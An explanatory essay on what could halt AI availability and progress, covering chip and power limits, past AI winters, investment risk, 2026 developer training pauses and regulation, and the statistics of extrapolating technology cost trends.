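Software needs upkeep too. In 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run on its chips, that no longer supported the V100. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s about five years earlier. Owners of old chips can keep using old versions of CUDA, but they then have to keep the rest of their software compatible with those versions. This is more a nuisance than a threat, because a program that runs a language model can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one in 2023 in about 700 lines of code.

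A long break in chip supply would probably affect new models first, because the leading companies use a large share of their chips for training and could move those chips to serving customers. If that were not enough, they would have to ration use. The obvious things to cut would be free use, video, tasks that keep a model working for hours, and old models that few people choose. OpenAI closed Sora and Anthropic planned to charge separately for Fable 5 in response to a much milder shortage, in which the supply of chips was still growing.

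Small models on ordinary laptops and phones would last longest, because there are so many of these machines and nobody has to coordinate them. A chip shortage could make AI scarcer and more expensive for years while people still knew how to build it. But engineers who stopped training large models would gradually get out of practice, as NASA did with flights to the Moon.

### Fixed models in a changing world

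A model that remains available can still become less useful, because its knowledge ends where its training data ends. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained pairs of language models on equal amounts of text and tested them on writing from 2018 and 2019. One model in each pair was trained on nothing written after 2017, while the other's training data included some text from the test period. The out-of-date models had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, between about 6 and 16 per cent higher, depending on the kind of text. They did worse the later the test text was written, and making them bigger did not solve the problem.

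Search tools fix much of this. In *FreshLLMs* (2023), Tu Vu and colleagues wrote 600 questions, including some with answers that change over time and some that rest on a false assumption. GPT-4, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021, got about 29 per cent right on its own under strict marking, and about 76 per cent when the researchers put search results into the prompt. It still missed about a quarter, which shows that the model must also pick out the right fact from the results and use it instead of what it learned in training. Its answers will also get worse if the search engine does.

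A model can learn more than isolated facts this way. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Similarly, an old model could use the manual for a programming language created after it was trained. But it would have to read the manual again for each new task, which takes time and memory, and someone would have to realise that it needs the manual.

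Most people who use hosted models rarely notice them ageing, because providers retire models before they get very old. Ageing matters more to someone who relies on a saved copy. A model from 2026 that runs without an internet connection could still write a good letter in 2031, but it would have no information about five years of new laws, medicines and software. Its owner could train it further on recent text for much less than the cost of a new model, if the chips and skills were still available.

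## What could stop new AI models from improving?

Users will keep getting up-to-date models only if developers keep training new ones, which takes money, chips, electricity and sometimes a government's permission. Funders have sharply cut their support for AI research before, in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and researchers call these periods AI winters.

### The AI winters

The first winter began with machine translation. American agencies had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when a committee known as ALPAC reported that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The agencies then withdrew most of their support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI methods worked on toy problems but would fail on real ones, where the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. The British government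 then stopped funding AI research at most universities. In the United States, Congress was pressing the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to fund only work with a direct military use. In the mid-1970s DARPA ended a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year.

Money returned to AI in the 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, which applied thousands of hand-written rules to jobs such as choosing the parts for a computer. The US government put $1 billion into its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, partly because it feared a similar Japanese project. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the systems failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran many of these systems, collapsed because ordinary workstations had caught up with them. New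 managers at DARPA cut its AI spending around the same time. By the end of 1993, according to one count, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total fall in funding, partly because many researchers stopped calling their work AI. But very little capability disappeared. The US Air Force began using a translation program called Systran in 1970, four years after the ALPAC report, and a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts in 1977. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a type of neural network that Google built into its translation service in 2016.

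The clearest loss was the Lisp machine itself. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 by 1988, and some programmers still say that nothing since has let them inspect and change running software so easily. But Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, later adapted its software to run on an ordinary workstation, and enthusiasts still use that software.

It is harder to say how much the AI winters delayed progress. Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis described how to train neural networks with several layers, but few researchers took up the method until 1986. Better funding might have shortened that twelve-year gap, but computers in 1990 would still have been far too slow for ChatGPT.

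In another winter, AI developers could keep selling the models they already have, whereas the earlier researchers had few customers and depended mostly on governments. But Werbos could do his research with little more than a desk, while a leading model now costs so much to train that a loss of funding would stop this kind of research almost completely.

### Computing power and electricity

Developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power, or compute, to train them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that ten times as much compute reduced a language model's prediction error by only about 11 per cent. To keep reducing the error by the same percentage, a developer has to keep multiplying its compute by ten.

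In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked how long the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing at its recent rate of about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. For each resource that might run short, the researchers estimated how much would be available in 2030, what share one developer could use for a single run, and how large a run that would allow.

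Their estimate of the electricity needed starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training took about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations and drew about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed for a given amount of training by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

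27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts

That is as much as several large power stations produce. The table gives the largest training run that each limit would allow in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's.

| Limit | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, using data centres across the US | 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 45,000 | 5,000 to 2.5 million |
| Training data | 100,000 | 3,000 to 10 million |
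| Time lost as chips wait for one another | 1.5 million | 150,000 to 5 million |

The study concluded that growth could probably continue until 2030, but with barely enough electricity. If the electricity supply is at the low end of the study's estimates, training runs would stop growing at the size the trend reaches in about 2028. The researchers assessed what is physically possible, and noted that developers would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

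The trend held for at least the next year. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 25 times as much compute to train as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier. That is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. But Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so a developer's best model isn't always the one trained with the most compute.

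Supplies of power and memory have since become tight, as the study suggested they might. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked enough buildings with power. Three companies make most of the world's fast memory, which the study had named as one of the main limits on chip production. As they switched factories to making memory for AI, ordinary memory became scarce and expensive. In December 2025 one of the three, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers and concentrate on bigger customers such as data centres. AI companies could outbid laptop and phone makers, so the shortage hurt other buyers first.

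By September 2026 AI customers were affected too. OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because existing ones were using GPT-6 Astra so heavily, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This is evidence of a shortage, but it does not show that training runs have stopped growing, because a company can turn away customers to keep chips for training.

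If compute stopped growing, better methods could still improve the models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, so a year of better methods had the same effect as 2.8 times as much compute. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this was like having 11 times as much each year. With better methods alone, and if gains followed Kaplan's pattern, models would improve a little under half as fast as before. Progress would probably be even slower, because researchers need spare chips to test new methods.

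The autumn's releases suggest that efficiency is still improving quickly. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Sol cost $1.01 per task and Astra $6.24, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI sets the prices behind these figures, so part of the fall could be a business decision. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that the new Astra did better than the old one on a test of professional work while using 22 per cent fewer output tokens.

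### If investors stopped paying

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft told investors early in 2026 that they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year, mostly on data centres and equipment for AI. AI developers' revenue was much smaller. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company to end the year with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, and that it had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue.

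David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital proposed a rough test of such spending in 2024. Nvidia's chip sales were about to reach a rate of $150 billion a year. Cahn assumed that chips make up half the cost of a data centre, so he doubled this to $300 billion. The companies that use the data centres also need a profit margin, so he doubled it again and concluded that AI would have to bring in $600 billion of revenue. Even on generous assumptions, he thought about $500 billion of this was missing.

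In any fast-growing industry, spending can run ahead of revenue because equipment bought this year earns money for several years. AI chips are an example, but the revenue has to arrive before they wear out or become obsolete, and nobody knows whether it will.

People who see a bubble also point to deals in which money seems to flow back to the company that invested it. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest users of its chips. Others reply that the largest spenders are very profitable companies and that customers want more AI than anyone can supply. OpenAI's closed subscription plan is only limited evidence of that demand, because Altman had said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on it. Customers who buy something below cost might not pay the full price.

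Investors were still confident in November 2026. That month, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

If investors lost confidence, it would probably affect new models before existing ones. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, spends $18 billion on running its models for customers, and spends another $25 billion on research and training. Investors cover the $13 billion loss. If they stop, the developer can cut research and training to $12 billion and keep serving its customers as before. A developer whose revenue doesn't cover the cost of running its models would also have to raise prices or ration use, so its customers would get less for their money.

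A technology can survive the bankruptcy of the company behind it, as Iridium's satellite-phone network did. Iridium's backers spent about $5 billion on the network, which opened in 1998 and attracted far too few customers. The company went bankrupt the next year, and its main backer planned to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere. New owners bought the network in 2000 for about $25 million, helped by a contract with the US Defense Department, and customers were soon making calls again. The network did not get a new generation of satellites until 2017.

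AI weights would be even easier to rescue than satellites, and cheap second-hand chips might lower the cost of running existing models. But chips lose their value in years, while buildings and power lines last for decades. After a long slump, anyone who wanted to train a leading model would have to buy most of the chips again.

### When developers hold back

In 2026, developers chose to slow down even though they had enough money and chips. They had found security problems in their own research and were worried about what their next models might be able to do. Such a choice played no part in the AI winters.

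| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses the training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
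| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest run the company had planned was still on hold. OpenAI said separately that other research continued.

The September pause was broader and included the company's own use of its best models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

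KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to 28 September. OpenAI's customers then waited seven weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. thezvi notes that it was also the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had defined this level as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The pauses therefore did not stop progress for long, and the model that followed them may speed it up. Nobody knows how good OpenAI's best model would have been by November without the pauses.

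Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

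Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's delay in training a new model, mainly because no outsider saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The author does believe Anthropic moved something, because its October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. He also points out that Anthropic kept releasing other models, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The delay cannot affect customers until the date the delayed model would have been ready.

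Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of the market's reaction to the delay, but investors clearly did not panic.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If a developer normally takes 90 days to get from one leading model to the next, and needs each model to start work on the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and reduce the pace by about 13 per cent. The proposed law would reduce it by 40 to 50 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

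Even at half the current pace, AI models may still improve quickly. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, halving the pace would only return it to its late 2025 level.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the same day that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, according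 to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

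Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If all the American developers stopped improving their models and the Chinese ones did not, a better model might take about a year to appear, or somewhat longer because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from. A company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals within months, and its customers could switch to one of them. Industry-wide improvement would stop only if nearly every leading developer in both countries held back together.

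OpenAI's proposal for jointly limiting AI capabilities has gaps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the company wants to measure progress partly by perplexity (how well a model predicts text). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity and still make its models much better at mathematics or programming. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check the figures or any penalty for breaking the limits.

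### What governments could stop

Amodei proposes a law that would let public agencies, or testers they license, block the training or release of a model that became much more capable without becoming safer. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that the US government already has some power over releases, but it relied on export controls that were not written as a general system for approving AI models.

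The European Union has broader powers over models on sale there. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

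These powers do not let the Commission stop a company from training a model in Texas or selling it in Japan. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, Europeans would lose a model that people elsewhere could still use. A developer might also decide not to launch a model in Europe, and Europeans would miss an improvement without losing anything they already used.

In 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks, until it had made changes, because Italy's data-protection authority objected to the way it handled personal information. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that hide a user's location. A national ban on a hosted model can therefore disrupt access, but some users may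 get around it, and it would have even less effect on open weights that people have already downloaded.

A law that limits training has to define which training it covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs stricter safety work, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a model trained at that threshold two years later with an eighth of the compute, and the presumption wouldn't apply. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate individual models, but it first has to notice that a model below the threshold has become capable enough.

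## How far ahead can a technology trend be extrapolated?

Extrapolation means extending a past trend into the future. People who expect AI to keep improving at its present rate are assuming that shortages, pauses and new laws will cause only small departures from the trend, or ones that cancel out. Researchers have measured how well extrapolation works for the costs of many older technologies. An established cost trend usually keeps its direction for ten years or more, but a ten-year forecast of the cost itself can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

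### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. These ranged from transistors, which got about 40 per cent cheaper each year, to Japanese beer, which got about 3 per cent cheaper. They worked with the logarithm of cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. In their model:

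log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ (mu), is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift, because each step starts where the last one ended.

A more familiar method is to fit a straight line to past data and extend it. This treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. Suppose a silicon shortage pushes the price of solar modules 20 per cent above the trend. The straight-line method predicts that the price will return to the trend next year, while the random walk starts its forecast from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

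The forecasts assumed that the average yearly change over the last m years would continue. For example, if a product's cost fell from $100 to $59 in five years, it fell by 10 per cent a year. At that rate it will cost about $21 in another ten years.

### Why the error grows so quickly

One of this forecast's two sources of error is future shocks, which will push the cost up or down. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add, and after τ (tau) years they contribute τK² to the expected squared error.

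The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies this average by τ to look τ years ahead, which multiplies its squared error by τ². Past and future shocks are unrelated, so the two parts add up:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster doesn't know K either and has to estimate it from the same few years. A short history can make a technology look much steadier than it is. If the error is measured in units of the estimated K, the formula therefore needs an extra factor:

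normalised mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The table gives the square root of this, the typical error, for a forecast based on five yearly changes. The last two columns convert this error into a factor by which the forecast cost is typically too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Typical error, in units of estimated yearly noise | Factor if yearly noise is 0.1 (about 10%) | Factor if yearly noise is 0.3 |
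|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 70 |

The ten-year error is five times the one-year error. It would be about three times as large if future shocks were the only source of error, but the estimate of the drift is also uncertain. Error in the drift contributes a sixth of the squared error after one year, half after five years and two-thirds after ten. In general, it contributes half when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the data cover.

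Using a history of 16 yearly changes instead of five reduces the typical ten-year error from 7.7 to 4.3. But even an unlimited history could not reduce it below 3.2 (the square root of ten), because future shocks would still be unpredictable.

### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They chose a past year, used only the six years of costs up to that point to forecast costs for up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

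The errors grew with time in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. One likely reason is that shocks are related, so an unusually expensive year tends to precede another. The corrected model adds a fraction θ (theta) of last year's shock to this year's, and the formula becomes:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

If θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. Farmer and Lafond found that a θ of 0.63 matched the actual errors well at nearly every forecast distance. For histories as short as five years, the formula is only approximate, and they relied on simulations. When the history is long and the forecast is distant, this θ multiplies the squared error by about 1.9 and the typical error by about 1.4.

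They chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the forecast errors, so the good match is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ from the individual technologies instead, they got about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Still, it is impressive that one value worked for forecasts looking 20 different distances ahead. The 6,391 forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because many of them cover overlapping years of the same technology.

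For histories of up to 16 yearly changes, forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate, by about as much as the theory predicts. If rates of progress had often changed abruptly, using older data would have made the forecasts worse. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

Other tests have given different results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both experts and statistical models tended to predict smaller falls in cost than occurred. The review also reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted a trend to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and that the counts up to 2018 all fell within the predicted range. This was an easy test, since they used 44 years of data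 to predict only four years ahead.

A good extrapolation can make the direction of a price fairly certain while leaving its level very uncertain, as the forecast for solar modules shows. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after their price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost as much or more in 2030 at about 5 per cent. Their formula gives a middle estimate of 15 cents per watt for 2030, in 2013 dollars, but the 95 per cent range runs from 2 cents to $1.13, which is more than 50 times as much.

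By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The middle estimate for 2024 was 27 cents, and the range was 6 cents to $1.24. Prices had fallen much faster than the trend but stayed just inside the range. Some manufacturers were selling at a loss, so costs had probably fallen less than prices.

Fast progress is also harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the rate of improvement, so a technology improving at a logarithmic rate of 0.1 a year had noise of about 0.1, and one improving at 0.5 had noise of about 0.4. A forecast from a steep trend therefore needs a much wider error range than one from a gentle trend, even if both trends have lasted equally long.

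### Progress with time or with production?

The random walk is a version of Moore's law, used here in its general sense to mean that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright described for aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number built cuts the unit cost by a constant fraction, a pattern that reactor builders failed to follow. Progress therefore slows if the total takes longer to double, whereas under Moore's law it depends only on the date.

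In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six rules would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on each year's production did worse over short periods. A rule that combined Moore's law with Wright's fitted the past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. A formula with more adjustable numbers can fit past data more closely, including chance variations that will not recur.

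The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. If cost falls at a rate a and total production grows at a rate r, then:

cost ∝ e^(−at) and total production ∝ e^(rt), so cost ∝ (total production)^(−a/r)

The last expression is Wright's law. For solar modules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates a at 0.121 and r at 0.318, so a/r is 0.38. Each doubling of total production therefore cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−0.38), or 23 per cent. Total production doubled about every 2.2 years, so this is equivalent to a fall of 11 per cent a year.

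Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, but were still only slightly more accurate than forecasts from the other law. Total production adds little information because summing many years of output evens out good and bad years.

The laws give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If solar modules keep getting cheaper at the old yearly rate, they will cost about 30 per cent of today's price in ten years. But if total production grows only half as fast, the price under Wright's law will be 55 per cent of today's. Progress in any technology that has depended on rapidly rising spending may likewise slow if spending grows more slowly.

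Past data can't show which forecast to believe. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially. Companies also make more of a product because it has become cheaper, so production can rise as cost falls even if companies learn nothing from building more units. A forecaster who expects spending to slow should probably calculate both forecasts.

### Recognising an S-curve

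Neither law includes a ceiling. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches its ceiling. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling. For example, if an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and an exponential both start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, the S-curve will be at 100x/(x + 99) when the exponential reaches x.

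| Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 34 | 48 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

If the exponential doubles every year, it reaches 10 after about three years and four months. By then the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 is only 8 per cent behind, and yearly noise of 10 per cent could easily hide the difference. The two S-curves are almost as hard to tell apart, although one will end up ten times as high as the other. The slowdown in the lower S-curve becomes obvious only around halfway to its ceiling, after more than six years. After ten years, a forecast based on the exponential would be 11 times too high.

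Fitting an S-curve to early data cannot reliably show where growth will level off, because many different ceilings fit the data almost equally well. Forecasters can also mistake a temporary slowdown for the end of progress. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes the number of transistors per unit of area on Intel's chips as a series of S-curves, with bursts of rapid growth separated by years of very little. At the end of one burst, a forecaster might have wrongly concluded that density had reached its limit.

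The long-run rate changed too. In 1965 Gordon Moore expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Over a decade, that revision lowers the expected growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

Farmer and Lafond give another example, noting that solar energy could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027 if its use kept growing exponentially. They compare this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar modules supply 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar modules supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The exponential projection will be far too high, while the agency's scenario now looks too cautious. Farmer and Lafond said that they had not tested their method on production.

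Knowing how a technology works can sometimes reveal a limit to its improvement before the limit shows up in data on past progress. For instance, fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has not fallen over the long term. Even if every other cost disappeared, the electricity would get only about 60 per cent cheaper unless plants used fuel more efficiently. Typical plants turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, and there is little room to raise that share.

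### Which technologies the data leave out

These tests include only technologies that lasted long enough for somebody to record their costs. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data without a gap. If 10 per cent of new technologies disappeared each year, only 35 out of 100 would last that long. Many of those that disappeared early had probably failed to get cheaper, so the tests overstate how common steady progress is.

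Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, because they found no clear improvement over the full period. This made sense for their purpose, but it used information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse for ten might have been dropped, although an early forecast for it would have been badly wrong. Removing half of the remaining technologies at random made little difference to the results, but this can't show how the excluded ones would have affected them. A database chosen this way would also leave out declines like the one Eroom's law describes.

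The sample is also narrow. They classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, including metals such as aluminium. Many of these series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis sharply raised the price of a major raw material. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a "strong sample bias" because researchers originally collected many of the series to illustrate learning curves.

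Nearly all the series measure the cost or price of one unit, which is a poor measure of what the unit can do. Television sets improved enormously, but an old set and a new one count as the same product in the data. Test scores also cannot rise above 100 per cent, whereas a cost can keep falling by 10 per cent a year without reaching zero. A new ability may be worthless to a buyer until it is reliable enough, and then suddenly become very valuable. The error formula is therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting the price of a fixed task, but there is much less evidence that it works for forecasting capabilities.

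### The record of long-range forecasts

People also forecast technology by judgement, without fitting a trend. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019), of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts at least ten years ahead had been. He concluded that we can learn very little from the past record, mainly because so few forecasts can be scored properly.

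| Forecast | Made in | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| World population will be 6.35 billion in 2000 | 1980 | Yes. It was about 6.1 billion |
| Carbon dioxide in the air will reach 380 parts per million by 2000 | 1972 | Yes. It was about 370 |
| The European Economic Community will have 370,000 megawatts of installed power in 2000 | 1967 | Yes, if it means nuclear power. Its successor, the EU, had about a third of that |
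| Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988 | 1964 | No, because "reliable" could mean anything |
| A central data store with wide access will be in use between 1971 and 1991 | 1964 | No, because "wide access" could mean thousands of people or billions |

The population and carbon dioxide forecasts did well, but both quantities change slowly and had been rising for a long time. The power capacity forecast was for a hundredfold increase in 30 years. Judging how much skill the successful forecasters had would require comparing their forecasts with simple extrapolations. Most also gave no probabilities, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but a bad one if they gave each 90 per cent.

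Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts but advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated almost every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, forecasters described the antennas that would be communicating with spacecraft in 1985. Those antennas were in place by 1972, so the study marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years, even though it was true in 1985.

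An earlier study, published by Richard Albright in 2002, did find a difference between fields. Experts assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely in 1967. They judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications to be right, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright thought this was because computing had followed steady trends. But the forecasts were often vague, and the experts knew what had happened since.

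Experts can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They suggest that vested interests and a tendency to copy colleagues can bias experts, and recommend using statistical forecasts alongside expert ones.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has produced the most careful evidence on expert judgement, though it concerns politics. In the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces from his 2005 book, experts' forecasts were poor even one or two years ahead, accounting for about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Longer-range forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, were only slightly worse, at about 13 per cent. These scores don't support the common claim that his work shows forecasts become worthless after five years.

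*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits some questions from 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. All of these forecasts could be scored by 2022. The paper uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better.

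| Topic | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead, but not on borders, where errors also grew about two and a half times as fast. On both topics, specialists beat a rule that used the true average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. This is evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible.

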